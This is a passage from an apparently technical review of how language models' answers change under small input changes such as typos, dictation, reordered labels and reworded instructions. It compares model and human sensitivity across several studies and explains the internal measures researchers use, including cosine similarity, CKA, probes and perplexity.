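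The comparison between the two models is uncertain. Romanou and colleagues estimated how much the results depend on the choice of benchmarks by repeatedly drawing six benchmarks at random from the six they used, with repeats allowed. The 95% interval for the worst loss from changes to words runs from 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 4.1 to 17.2 points for GPT-5.

The open-weight models were three versions of Meta's Llama and three of Alibaba's Qwen. Their worst losses from changes to words were between 7.1 and 9.4 points, so the commercial models were not clearly more robust. The two groups differed more when the input was padded with quotation marks. This lowered the scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 by less than 2 points, but lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model in the test, by 21.6 points.

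Altering the questions can also change which model looks best, which matters to anyone choosing a model from a league table. Among the six open-weight models, a single change altered the ranking in 63% of cases. Rank correlation, which measures how similar two orderings are (1 for identical, 0 for unrelated), was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation but only 0.63 for padding with line breaks. Some models had similar scores to begin with. The three Qwen models averaged 81.5%, 78.5% and 75.7% on the original questions, so a loss of 3 or 4 points by one of them could be enough to swap two places.

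Combining changes usually made results worse. With Qwen3 8B on MMLU, some pairs of changes reduced accuracy by up to 45 points, and the order of the two changes affected the result.

Accuracy fell most on HumanEval, where changes to words reduced Llama 3.3 70B from 47.6% to 1.8% and Qwen3 32B from 37.2% to 0.9%. The models often copied the errors into their programs, for example by writing "numbe r" where the code needed "number", and the programs then failed to run even if their logic was right. Hu and colleagues also tested HumanEval, but they used other models and fewer typos, and altered only the description in ordinary English, not the code in the prompt. No kind of typing error lowered scores by more than 2.5 points on average. The near-total failures in Brittlebench are therefore weak evidence about whether the models understood the task.

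Brittlebench measures how much models' answers change when questions are altered. No one gave the altered questions to people, so the results can't show whether people's answers would have changed less.

### Whether step-by-step reasoning helps

Writing out its reasoning before answering could help a model work out what a damaged question means. Romanou and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus 4.5 on almost 84,000 questions, using typos, missing function words and extra spaces. Reasoning corrected 4.1% of the answers and changed 1.7% from right to wrong, but the damage to the questions still lowered accuracy almost as much as it did without reasoning. Accuracy fell by 2.8 points without step-by-step reasoning (from 92.0% to 89.2%) and by 2.4 points with it (from 93.0% to 90.6%).

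One possible reason is that damaging the question also affects the reasoning. GPT-5 graded the written reasoning from 0 to 100 and gave slightly lower grades when the question was damaged. Another possible reason is that the standard instructions for the multiple-choice questions already allowed the model to reason before answering, which may have reduced the contrast.

Hu and colleagues found that reasoning helped much more with typing errors. They ran Qwen3 8B on 164 maths problems with its built-in reasoning switched off and on. Replacing letters at random lowered the score by 7.3 points without reasoning and had no measurable effect with it. Replacing letters with their neighbours on the keyboard lowered it by 6.8 points without reasoning and 1.8 with it. For questions in the style of casual speech, reasoning only reduced the loss from 6.4 points to 5.5. The sample is too small for exact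 figures, but reasoning may help more with maths problems than with multiple-choice questions, and more with misspelt words than with rearranged sentences.

### The objection that marking is to blame

Concern about small changes grew partly out of work on prompt formatting. According to Romanou and colleagues, Melanie Sclar and colleagues showed in 2023 that changing the capitals, spaces or separators in a prompt can significantly affect a model's performance. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues report that labelling the answer options with numbers instead of letters completely reversed the ranking of four open-weight models on a set of science questions from ARC. But they argue that much of this apparent sensitivity comes from how researchers mark the answers.

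Two common ways of marking a model's answers don't take the meaning of its reply into account. One searches the reply for a fixed pattern, such as a letter after the word "Answer". The other checks which of the listed options the model gives the highest probability, without generating a reply. Both can mark a model wrong when it would have answered correctly. For example, if the question is which month comes after April and option B is May, the model's most likely reply might be "The answer is May", and it might give the letter B alone a low probability. A new format can therefore change the score by changing only how the model would phrase its answer.

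Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, each with twelve prompt templates. The templates differed in the wording of the instructions and the labels of the options, but not in the questions. The researchers scored the answers with each benchmark's conventional method, where one existed, and then with a language model as a judge. The judge was given the question, the correct answer and the reply, and checked whether the reply meant the same as the correct answer.

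With conventional marking, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on ARC ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points, compared with about half a point with the judge. The rankings of the four open-weight models also became more stable with the judge. The average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC, from 0.42 to 0.74 on OpenbookQA, another set of science questions, and from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA. The GPQA correlation is still low, so better marking did not make every ranking reliable.

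A program can also mark well if it recognises different forms of the same answer. On a benchmark of maths problems, the conventional method already treated equivalent expressions as equal, and the rank correlation was 0.96 with either method.

To check the judge, Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all twelve templates. People and the judge closely agreed. Across all benchmarks, 27% of the questions people marked were answered correctly under some templates and wrongly under others. The share was 48% on GPQA. It was 14% even on ARC, where Gemma 2's accuracy hardly varied, so the changes there must largely have cancelled out. Twelve attempts offer many chances for an answer to flip, and some flips may be random, but marking errors cannot explain them.

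The objection therefore applies much more to large swings in accuracy caused by a new format than to changes in individual answers. We also can't tell whether it applies to typos, because Hua and colleagues didn't alter the questions.

### Which results survive the objection

Brittlebench is partly exposed to the problem because its program accepts only an option that the model places between two markers, and counts any other reply as wrong. The result for Llama 3.1 8B and quotation marks looks especially doubtful. When the prompt also contained a few solved examples, the model's accuracy fell from 33.1% to 10.7%. Guessing would get roughly 20 to 25% on these benchmarks, so many of the answers marked wrong were probably replies that the program could not read.

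Unreadable replies may explain part of Claude Opus 4.5's loss, but not all of it. In the main results, three kinds of input change lowered its score by an average of 5.1 points. In the analysis of step-by-step reasoning, which excluded questions with unreadable replies, the same changes lowered its score by 2.8 points when it answered without reasoning. The two analyses may weight the benchmarks differently, so unreadable replies may not account for the whole difference between these figures.

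The best evidence that marking alone doesn't explain the wrong answers comes from Hu and colleagues, who read 20 wrong answers that Llama 3.1 8B gave to chatty rewrites of maths problems. Three of the rewrites had changed the meaning of the problem, but the other errors were real. None came from the format of the answer or faulty arithmetic. In eleven cases, the model had dropped a fact or connected it to the wrong thing, and in five it had answered the wrong final question.

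One problem concerned two DVDs that each last for 1,000 plays. One has been played 356 times and the other 135 times, so they have 644 and 865 plays left, or 1,509 together. After the rewrite, the model took 1,000 as the limit for both DVDs combined and answered 509, which is the correct answer to that different problem. This evidence comes from one fairly small model and one kind of rewrite, so it can't rule out marking errors elsewhere.

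### Typing errors in twelve languages

Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open-weight models in twelve languages using MulTypo, a program that generates keyboard-based typos. They set the number of typos at 10%, 40% or 70% of the number of words and left the instructions unchanged. The tasks were deciding whether one sentence follows from another, answering multiple-choice questions, solving maths problems and translating.

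The table shows the relative loss at the 10% rate for models given extra training to follow instructions. Model sizes are in billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

| Model family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1, 4 and 12) | 9.9% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| OLMo 2 (1, 7 and 13) | 9.5% | 7.9% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3 (1.7, 4 and 8) | 5.7% | 8.2% | 5.7% |

Typos lowered larger models' scores less in two families, but size made no consistent difference in the third. The extra training improved results on clean text, but neither it nor adding more solved examples to the prompt made the models more robust. Robustness depended a lot on the task. The models were fairly robust when deciding whether one sentence follows from another, but the Qwen models' average on maths problems fell from around 40% on clean text to around 27% at the highest rate of typos.

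The effect also varied by language. At the 10% rate, English results worsened by 5.6% for Qwen and 3.0% for OLMo but improved by 2.0% for Gemma, which suggests that small differences can be noise. Bengali results worsened by 17.5% for Qwen and 10.6% for Gemma. Russian results worsened by 15.8% for OLMo but only 4.7% for Qwen. Zhao and colleagues suspect that models cope better in languages with ample training data and a Latin script. Most other tests use only English, so their results may be too optimistic for people who write in other languages.

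The way typos are generated can matter as much as their number, so a figure for "robustness to typos" means little without both the rate and the method. Zhao and colleagues tested Gemma 3 4B on the same maths problems with different kinds of errors. At a 10% rate, the model solved 53.8% of the problems with keyboard-based typos, 46.9% with random typos and 53.3% with errors taken from Wikipedia's edit history. At 70%, it solved 38.8%, 12.0% and 16.4%, respectively. Some of the Wikipedia errors replace a word with one that has a different meaning, so typing errors may not explain all of the drop there.

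### Typing compared with speaking

People also dictate their questions, and a dictation program may rewrite what they said before a model receives it. Hu and colleagues tested their typing errors and simulated dictation on five open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using six benchmarks and scoring about 550,000 answers.

The six kinds of typing error reduced accuracy by a relative 3.0% on average. The six spoken versions reduced it by 9.7%, or by 7.4% after a language model removed rewrites that changed the meaning. Among the typing errors, replacing a letter at random reduced accuracy the most (5.9%) and leaving out a space the least (0.9%). Errors that kept all the original letters, such as swapping two or doubling one, reduced accuracy less than those that replaced a letter.

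Accuracy stayed roughly level until about 12% of the words contained an error, then declined. On GSM8K, some types of error lowered accuracy by 30 to 40 points when every word contained one. Errors did more harm when they were concentrated in fewer words. Three errors in each of 20% of the words lowered accuracy about twice as much as one error in each of 50%. Hu and colleagues explain that context can reveal what a word should be when one letter is wrong, but often can't when three are. Brittlebench's typos affect about half the words, well past the point where accuracy starts to fall.

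Models scored lower on spoken questions than on typed ones only when they had to write out a solution. On maths and programming, the gap was 6 to 7 points, and every model scored lower on each of these benchmarks. There was no clear gap on the two multiple-choice benchmarks. The listed options may help a model work out what an unclear question means. If so, multiple-choice tests would understate how much such changes affect ordinary requests.

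Hesitations such as "um" explain only part of the loss. Adding them to clean questions lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, but deleting them from the spoken versions did not improve it. The best predictor of the loss was the share of the original question's tokens that remained after the change. Across 18 kinds of change, this share had a correlation of 0.79 with the effect on accuracy. Adding tokens was much more weakly related to the loss.

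Hu and colleagues also shuffled the answer options and updated the answer key to match. Average accuracy rose by 0.6 points on one benchmark and fell by 0.4 on the other, both well within the normal variation between runs. This is evidence that reordering doesn't generally lower these models' accuracy, but individual answers may still have changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

### A test of GPT-5.2

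Both commercial models in Brittlebench date from 2025. *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a later one, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with typos from MulTypo. On MMLU, GPT-5.2 scored 85.7% on clean questions, 84.9% with typos at the 10% rate, 83.9% at 40% and 80.8% at 70%. DeepSeek-V3.2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 83.6% on clean questions and 81.6%, 80.4% and 77.3% at the same typo rates. Liu and colleagues ran the models with random sampling switched on, so GPT-5.2's drop of 0.8 points at the lowest rate may be due to chance. Its loss of about 5 points at the highest rate is small for text with so many errors.

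This doesn't show that GPT-5.2 is more robust than GPT-5, because Liu and colleagues used different typos from those in Brittlebench and only one of the six multiple-choice benchmarks. The model was also much less stable on a test of following instructions, where a program checks whether a reply meets requirements such as a particular length or format. Its score fell from 78.4% to 52.9% at the highest rate of typos. Some of those instructions name a word that the reply must contain, and a typo in that word changes the task, which may explain part of the fall.

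Liu and colleagues also had a program rewrite the MMLU questions in the English of beginners with various first languages. When the rewritten questions contained no typos, GPT-5.2 still scored 12 to 17 points lower, a far larger drop than the worst typos caused. The rewriting simplifies grammar and vocabulary throughout, and may lose details that the answer depends on. We would need to know whether people can still answer the rewritten questions before counting the drop as sensitivity to a small change.

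## Giving people and models the same changes

A model that loses five points of accuracy to typos is more sensitive than people only if people lose fewer than five points on the same questions. Most researchers who measure sensitivity test only models and assume that the changes would hardly affect people.

Assumptions about how people would respond can be wrong. According to *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023), Albert Webson and Ellie Pavlick found that models did unexpectedly well with irrelevant or deliberately misleading instructions, and assumed that people would not. Their follow-up study with people disproved this.

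### What has to match

People and the model should get the same items, in both the original and altered versions. They should also get the same instructions, because a warning that the text contains errors could help either of them ignore the errors. Each side should give the same number of answers per item, since small sets of answers differ by chance more than large ones. Both sides should also be scored on the same measure, because which side looks more sensitive can depend on whether the measure is accuracy, the share of answers that change, or the distance between two sets of answers.

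The source of the variation is harder to match. Ten people answer differently partly because they have different opinions and habits, whereas ten answers from one model differ only because it draws tokens at random. Researchers can turn that randomness up or down.

Both sides would also answer the unaltered items twice, to show how much their answers vary when nothing has changed. If d is the distance between two sets of answers, the quantity of interest is

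extra sensitivity of the model = [d_model(original, altered) − d_model(original, repeat)] − [d_people(original, altered) − d_people(original, repeat)]

Suppose 12% of a model's answers change when the questions contain typos, and 7% change when it answers the unaltered questions a second time. Suppose the figures for people are 9% and 6%. Typos then account for roughly 5 points in the model and 3 in people, so the model's extra sensitivity is about 2 points. None of the experiments below measured all four quantities. Most often, they lack a second set of human answers to the unaltered questions.

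### Ten people against a hundred model answers

Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) came fairly close to this design in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* They altered the instructions for labelling short texts and gave the same versions to people and to five open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B, Falcon3 7B and Mistral 7B). People did two of the tasks, rating how offensive a text is and naming the emotion in it. Neither task has a single right answer. For example, "the dog ran towards me" may suggest joy to one reader and fear to another.

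For each task, people received the ordinary instruction or one of nine variants. Some variants changed the order of the labels or put a typo in them. Others replaced the labels, added definitions, or asked for a confidence score. Ten people from Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants, labelled each text under each instruction. All lived in the United States and spoke English as their first language. Each person saw only one version of the instruction per task and labelled 20 texts, plus two attention checks. The models gave 100 answers to each combination of text and instruction.

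The human part covered about a tenth of the texts in the original collections and cost £2,400, which may help explain why such experiments are rare.

### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

Without right answers there is no accuracy to compare, so Li and colleagues measured how far the distribution of answers moved. Suppose P gives the share of answers that each label received under the ordinary instruction, Q gives the shares under the altered one, and M is the average of the two. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is

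JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), where D(P‖M) = Σ P(x) × log₂(P(x) / M(x))

The sum runs over all labels x. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no label in common.

The measure has a drawback when there are few answers. Suppose ten people judge a comment and 6 call it offensive. Another ten people get exactly the same instruction, and 4 of them call it offensive. M is then an even split, and both halves of the formula contain the same value:

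0.6 × log₂(0.6 / 0.5) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4 / 0.5) = 0.158 − 0.129 = 0.029

The divergence is 0.029 bits even though nothing changed. If both labels are equally popular, two sets of ten answers differ by about 0.04 bits on average, and two sets of 100 differ by about 0.004. This difference grows with the number of labels.

These figures illustrate the problem but can't be compared directly with published scores. A score also depends on the number of labels, the base of the logarithm and whether the researchers take the square root, as some programs do.

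### Why people's scores were higher but steadier

The average score was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for the models, with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.14. Because the models' scores varied so much more, the higher average for people may not mean that they were more easily moved. The table shows some of the results. An asterisk marks changes that shifted people's answers by a statistically significant amount.

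| Change to the instruction | Offensiveness: five models | Offensiveness: people | Emotion: five models | Emotion: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different conjunction | 0.03–0.10 | 0.31 | 0.02–0.04 | 0.32 |
| Request to be careful | 0.04–0.15 | 0.30 | 0.04–0.09 | 0.34* |
| Typo in the labels | 0.09–0.51 | 0.29 | 0.14–0.35 | 0.34* |
| Labels in capitals | 0.11–0.45 | 0.30 | 0.04–0.20 | 0.32 |
| Labels reversed (offensiveness) or shuffled (emotion) | 0.18–0.48 | 0.32* | 0.12–0.25 | 0.29 |
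| Different number of labels (offensiveness) or synonyms (emotion) | 0.35–0.57 | 0.35* | 0.35–0.48 | 0.44* |

The first row is the most helpful for interpreting the others, because changing a conjunction, such as putting "or" before the last label, barely alters the instruction. The models' scores were near zero, but people still scored 0.31 and 0.32. Much of the human average is therefore probably noise from having only ten answers per text. Li and colleagues also attribute the higher human scores to the smaller sample. They could have reduced the imbalance by drawing ten of each model's answers at a time, or measured the noise directly by giving a second group of ten people the ordinary instruction.

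The steadiness of people's scores is better evidence that people are less sensitive, but the choice of variants exaggerates the contrast. Li and colleagues first tested all their variants on the models and chose six of the nine because they had caused the largest, middling or smallest shifts, which gave the models' scores a wide spread. People's scores might have varied more if the variants had been chosen for their large and small effects on people.

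Li and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may also have stopped reading the instruction once they knew the task, even though it appeared before every text. A model processes the whole instruction every time. Being able to skip what they already know helps people in everyday use, but it doesn't show that their reading is more robust.

### People were not immune

Li and colleagues used chi-squared tests to check whether people had responded to the changes at all. These tests compare how often each label was chosen with how often it would be expected if the instruction made no difference. Eight of the 18 comparisons were significant at the 5% level, whereas chance alone would produce about one.

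The changes that significantly affected people's responses include reversed label order in one of the two tasks (offensiveness) and a label typo in the other (emotion). This qualifies the paper's main finding that typos and reversed labels affect people less than models. The finding may still be right, but the researchers did not directly test the difference between people and models.

But the tests may overstate people's sensitivity, because they treat the texts as independent although each person labelled 20 of them. Someone who is easily offended will give all 20 higher ratings, so a few such people in one group can make it look as if the instruction had an effect.

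For typos, the headline result also covers only those in the labels, which are the words people had to choose from. Typos elsewhere in the instruction moved the models much less, with scores between 0.03 and 0.11 in the offensiveness task, but people never saw those versions. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether an ordinary slip in the wording affects models more than people.

The models also differed widely. In the offensiveness task, a label typo gave Falcon3 a score of 0.51 and Llama 3.3 70B a score of 0.09. Llama 3.3 70B, the largest of the five models, was the steadiest in all four tasks. But the answers of Falcon3 and the smaller Llama model were generally closer to people's, so a model can resemble people in its answers without being as steady as they are.

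### Survey questions with scrambled letters

Tjuatja and colleagues used survey questions, where the effects of wording on people have long been documented. They took questions from a survey panel run by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and built 2,578 pairs of original and altered versions. Some alterations are known to change people's answers, such as reversing the options, replacing "not allow" with "forbid", or turning a neutral question into one that invites agreement. The rest were three kinds of letter errors that the researchers expected people to ignore: an occasional wrong letter, two letters swapped in each word, and words with all their inner letters scrambled.

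Seven models based on Meta's Llama 2 and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 each gave 50 answers to each version. For each kind of alteration, the researchers counted how often the models chose the relevant options before and after, then tested whether the average change differed from zero. A human-like model's answers would shift in the same direction as people's when the wording changed and would not shift in response to the letter errors.

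All nine models changed their answers significantly in response to letter errors, and none matched people on all five wording effects. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 without chat training came closest, but letter errors still changed its answers to the questions testing three of the five effects.

Three of the models had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards replies people prefer, and had direct counterparts without that training. These chat versions generally responded less to the wording effects and more to the letter errors. In 29 comparisons where letter errors had a significant effect on both versions, the effect was larger in the chat version 23 times, and 81% larger on average. This training may therefore make models less like human survey respondents, at least for this generation of models.

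Tjuatja and colleagues also checked whether the models changed their answers more when they were undecided. They measured indecision by the normalised entropy of the answers to the original question:

H = −Σ pᵢ × log₂ pᵢ / log₂ n

Here pᵢ is the share of answers that went to option i, and n is the number of options. H is 0 if the model always chooses the same option and 1 if it chooses all of them equally often. In earlier research, changes in wording had less effect on people who were confident in their opinions. Seven of the nine models showed no such relationship, and in the other two it was weak. This is some evidence against the idea that models change their answers only when they were already close to switching, though it applies only to the wording effects and not to the letter errors.

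Tjuatja and colleagues did not give people the altered questions. They relied on earlier studies for the direction in which people's answers would shift. That is reasonable for a single swapped pair of letters, because readers cope well with such errors. It is less safe for the scrambled version, in which "allowed" becomes "aewolld" and most longer words in the question are similarly scrambled.

The significance tests aren't equally sensitive either. Fifty model answers to each of up to 271 questions can reveal a small average shift that a survey of ordinary size would miss. If letter errors moved people's answers by one percentage point, a survey researcher might well report no effect, while the same shift in a model could be statistically significant. The results are good evidence that these models respond to letter errors, but they don't establish that people would respond less.

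### Sentences that were hard for models in 2020

*The Sensitivity of Language Models and Humans to Winograd Schema Perturbations* (Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2020), an older experiment, did collect new answers from people. It used sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people or things, and readers need common sense to tell which. For example, "he" refers to the son in "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so heavy", but to the man if "weak" replaces "heavy".

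The researchers altered 285 such sentences in up to seven ways that left the right answer unchanged. They changed the tense, made the people plural, swapped male names for female ones or the reverse, put the sentence in the passive, inserted a relative clause, added an adverb, or substituted synonyms and other names. Three people answered each version online, and the majority's answer counted as the human answer. The models were BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa, early language models much smaller than today's.

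The table gives accuracy on the original sentences, the average change in accuracy after an alteration, and the share of altered sentences for which the answer stayed the same. The last row is for a simple program that picks whichever candidate tends to occur with the deciding words.

| | Accuracy on originals | Change in accuracy | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (majority of three) | 97.9% | −3.8 points | 94.3% |
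| BERT | 61.8% | −1.3 points | 81.4% |
| XLNet | 64.6% | −2.8 points | 75.0% |
| RoBERTa | 69.8% | −5.2 points | 79.3% |
| RoBERTa with task training | 88.4% | −1.1 points | 95.2% |
| Word-association program | 54.4% | −2.1 points | 96.3% |

The changes lowered accuracy about equally for people and the three untrained models. People's error rate more than doubled, a larger relative increase than the models had. But the models changed a far larger share of their answers. Both can be true because the models scored not much above the 50% expected from guessing, so a change could correct nearly as many of their answers as it spoiled. People were almost always right at first, so nearly every answer they changed was a new mistake.

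Steadiness alone isn't a sign of understanding, though. The word-association program kept its answer more often than people did because it didn't use most of the sentence, and it was barely more accurate than a coin toss.

The untrained models were most easily moved by changes to individual words. After a gender swap, RoBERTa gave the same answer only 61% of the time, compared with 93% for people. People had more trouble with passives and relative clauses, which take more effort to read, but still kept their answers about 91% of the time. The untrained models kept theirs on 70 to 84% of those sentences.

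Taking the majority answer of three people makes people look steadier than a single reader would be. All three agreed on about 82% of the original sentences. If each person were right 93.5% of the time, independently of the others, all three would agree about that often, and the majority would be right on 99% of the sentences. But any two of them would agree on only 88%. This calculation is rough because people tend to get the same hard sentences wrong, but it suggests that one person's answers would be noticeably closer to the models' 75 to 81% than the table implies.

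Some of the human errors also came from ambiguous sentences or from haste. Three linguistics graduate students reviewed 99 examples that the majority of online participants had got wrong. They judged 10 too ambiguous to solve and correctly answered 67 of the other 89.

After training on about 40,000 sentences of the same kind, the RoBERTa model's answers were as stable under small changes as those of the human majority. Around 2,500 examples produced most of the improvement. The original gap was therefore not a fixed property of such models. Abdou and colleagues add that people are stable without this training, which leaves open whether the model had learned to reason or only to handle this type of test.

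### People also change their answers when one object replaces another

The strongest challenge to the idea that people are steadier than models comes from Studdiford and Lupyan's *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, first posted in June 2026. They wrote 433 short problems about everyday situations and gave them to 142 people and 46 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each person answered 55 problems, so about 18 people saw each one on average.

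In one type of problem, a painting is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the question is whether the painting is now north or south of him. It is still north. Replacing the painting with a mountain doesn't change the answer, but both people and models were right more often about distant things such as mountains and cities than about nearby ones such as paintings.

When the researchers retested another group of people on the questions they had got wrong, a first error made a second one 3.84 times as likely, so the errors were not just slips. People and models also tended to get the same questions wrong. In 15 of 22 groups of problems, Google's Gemma 4 12B predicted individual people's answers about as well as the average human answer did. DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer reasoning for problems that more people got wrong.

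The problems most relevant to sensitivity are a smaller set that differ in a single object. In one, coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. Asked whether the coffee gets warmer or colder, 79% of people correctly said colder. When stew replaced the coffee, fewer than 1% gave that answer. People were also twice as likely to think the table would get wet when an empty teapot was knocked over as when an empty jar was.

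These effects on people are larger than those of any typo in the experiments above. But the stew problem doesn't meet this report's standard for a small change. Almost no one reaches the intended answer, though guessing between two options would be right 50% of the time, so people must be reading the situation differently, perhaps by imagining that the stew is being cooked. The researchers' answer is the same, but the new word has changed what readers take the problem to be about, which a typo normally doesn't do.

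The similarity between people and models is also limited. On the one-object problems, Gemma 4 12B was even more sensitive to the choice of object than people were. Its answers correlated with people's at 0.40, which accounts for 16% of the variance. The most accurate models resembled people less because they avoided mistakes that people often made.

Studdiford and Lupyan then looked for the source of the resemblance in the models' attention heads, the parts of a layer that pass information between tokens. Some heads responded mainly to the objects in a problem and others mainly to relations such as "north of". Switching off the object heads reduced the match with people's answers more than switching off the relation heads or a random selection of heads. They conclude that both people and models rely heavily on pattern matching in this kind of reasoning. The intervention shows this only for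 the models, since the evidence for people is their pattern of errors, which other mechanisms could also produce.

### Who is more sensitive to what

The clearest evidence that models are more easily moved than people comes from changes to names, gender and number, although the models tested date from 2020 and the gap closed with training. Label typos and capitals probably also move models more than people. They affected several of the models that Li and colleagues tested far more than a change of conjunction did, while people's scores stayed close to their noise level except for one label typo. The effect of letter errors in the body of a question is well documented for models but mostly assumed for people.

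People and models both respond when the available labels change, but most such changes aren't small, since a scale with more steps calls for different answers. Reversing the labels on a rating scale is a small change that affects both, and it probably affects models more. Each of the five models scored at least 0.15 higher for reversed labels than for a change of conjunction, while people scored 0.32 for reversed labels and 0.31 for a change of conjunction. Swapping one everyday object for another can also mislead both, though whether it misleads models more than people depends on the model. Gemma 4 12B was more sensitive than people, but the most accurate models avoided many of the errors people made.

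In a few cases, people seem to be more sensitive than models. Asking them to be careful changed how people labelled emotions, but it was among the changes that affected the models least. Changes in survey wording also shift people's answers in predictable directions, while chat models often respond weakly or in the opposite direction. That can be an advantage if the goal is a consistent answer, but a drawback if the model stands in for survey respondents.

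No experiment found so far gives current frontier models and people the same ordinary typos, stray spaces and reordered options. The closest, by Studdiford and Lupyan, includes GPT-5.2 but changes the objects in a problem rather than the spelling or layout. Giving people a sample of the altered questions that Romanou and colleagues used to test GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 would fill part of the gap. One group would need to answer the original questions, another the altered versions, and a third the originals again to measure the noise.

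## Tracing a small change inside a model

A model's answer alone doesn't show where in the model a typo caused an error, or whether the typo changed the hidden states without changing the answer. Researchers who have the model's weights can run the original and altered text through it and compare the hidden states layer by layer. The internal measurements below therefore come from open-weight models, most of them small. These measurements have no counterpart in people.

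### Measuring how far a hidden state moves

The simplest measure is the angle θ between a token's hidden state in the original text, h, and in the altered text, h′:

cos θ = (h · h′) / (‖h‖ × ‖h′‖)

Here h · h′ is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and ‖h‖ is the length of h, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Many papers report cos θ itself and call it cosine similarity. It is 1 for states that point the same way and 0 for states at right angles.

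The angle doesn't show whether the movement affects the answer. If only the sign of the first number decides between "yes" and "no", moving a state from (1, 10) to (−1, 10) changes the answer but turns the state by only 11 degrees, while moving it from (1, 10) to (1, −10) turns it by 169 degrees without changing the answer. The angle also ignores changes in length, and a figure such as 20 degrees means little without knowing the usual angle between states for unrelated texts.

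Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares many hidden states at once. Put the states for the original text into a table X, with one row per token, and those for the altered text into a table Y. After subtracting each column's average,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ now means the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The result is close to 1 if tokens that had similar states in the original text also have similar states in the altered text. It is close to 0 if the two patterns are unrelated.

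CKA does not detect movements that all the tokens share. If an edit rotated every hidden state by 90 degrees in the same way, the angle would be large but CKA would still be 1. A few very large numbers can also dominate the result. The comparison makes sense only if each row of X describes the same token as the matching row of Y.

### Measuring whether information survives

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's hidden states. They often grade it by its AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

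Suppose a probe gives three true statements scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three false ones 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in 7 of the 9 true-false pairs, so the AUC is 0.78. If a typo lowered all six scores by 0.3, the AUC would stay the same because the ranking would not change. But someone who treats every score above 0.5 as "true" would now accept one statement instead of three.

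A low AUC can mean that the information is gone, that it has moved to another layer or token, or that it takes a form this probe can't detect. A high AUC shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it.

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. For a text of N tokens, u₁ to u_N,

PPL = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁))

A model that gave every token a probability of 1/10 would have a perplexity of 10. The logarithm of the perplexity is the model's average loss per token. A text with high perplexity can still be easy to understand. Perplexity also depends on how the tokenizer splits the text, because the average is taken over tokens.

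### How models put split words back together

To see how models handle split words without the complication of a misspelling, researchers can cut a correctly spelt word in an unusual place.

*From Tokens to Words* took words that Llama 2 7B normally receives as one token, such as "cats", and split them at random, for instance into "ca" and "ts". At each layer, it compared the hidden state of the last piece with the starting vector of every token in the model's vocabulary. Around layer 15 of 32, the nearest vector was that of the original word for more than 80% of the words. For 93.2% of the words, the original was nearest in at least one layer.

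The results were much worse when the researchers swapped, deleted or inserted a letter. The last piece then matched the correctly spelt word about 40% of the time at the best layer, and 66% of the words matched in at least one layer. The test counts a state as a failure even if it is only slightly closer to a related word, so the model may recover the gist of a misspelt word more often than this.

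Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced in more detail how a model reassembles split words. They measured success by the cosine similarity between the last piece's state and the whole word's state near the end of the model. In the fifth of cases with the highest similarity, the split and whole words led to the same most probable next token 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth.

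Where a word is split can change what a model predicts next. When "advanced" is split into "ad" and "vanced", Llama 2 7B predicts continuations such as "technology", just as it does when the word is whole. When the split is "advance" and "d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". Tokenizers would not normally split the word in either place, but the example shows that a model can fail to recognize a word even when every letter is correct.

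In Busigin and Pinter's experiment, the model reassembles "po" and "or" into "poor" fairly well, but it does badly with "err" and "or". Because the last piece is the same, any difference between the two runs at that piece must come from the earlier one. To find out which part of the model reassembles words, Busigin and Pinter copied the output of one component from a successful run into a failed one. Copying the output of the second layer's attention heads, which pass information between tokens, closed on average 53% of the gap between the failed word's state and the successful word's.

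They then compared words that share a first piece, such as "fo" in "folder" and "food". Copying the attention output now closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the output of the feed-forward step, which processes each token's state separately, closed 53%. Attention seems to bring in information about the earlier piece, and the feed-forward step seems to combine it with the last piece. Busigin and Pinter found the same two stages in twelve models, always within roughly the first third of the layers.

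Because models reassemble words in their early layers, if a typo disrupts this step, most of the later layers receive the wrong representation of the word, although they may still be able to infer the word from its context.

### What a misspelling adds to a split

*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* compares three versions of each text to separate the effect of misspelling a word from the effect of splitting it into more tokens. One version is clean, one contains a typo, and one is spelt correctly but split into as many tokens as the version with the typo. For example, if the typo "youneg" is split into "you" and "neg", the control splits "young" into "y" and "oung".

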